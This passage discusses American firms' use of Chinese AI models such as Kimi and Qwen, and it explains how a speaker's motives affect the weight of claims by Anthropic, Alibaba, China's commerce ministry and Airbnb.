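American companies that build on Chinese models want to keep using them. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Cursor's maker, which now belongs to SpaceX, and the delivery company DoorDash have used Kimi models. Thomson Reuters uses a retrained version of Qwen. Developers of American open-weight models, including Meta and Nvidia, could win some of these customers if Washington discouraged the use of Chinese models. But Nvidia would lose sales if Chinese labs couldn't use its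 chips.

A claim is weak evidence when the speaker has a strong motive to make it, because they would probably make it whether or not it was true. Such a claim can still be true. Anthropic's count of Alibaba's requests may be accurate even though Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and the Chinese commerce ministry was right that K3 appeared too soon after Fable 5 to be a copy of it, though the ministry would have defended Moonshot anyway. Admissions that weaken a speaker's own case are better evidence, such as Anthropic's praise for Chinese researchers and the paper in which Alibaba's researchers described training on GPT-4's output.

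A motive can also change what a company emphasizes without making it say anything untrue. Chan reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, once said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast, capable and inexpensive. After House investigators wrote to Airbnb, it told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". The statements can both be true, because Chesky was describing one agent and the later statement covers all of Airbnb's AI activity.
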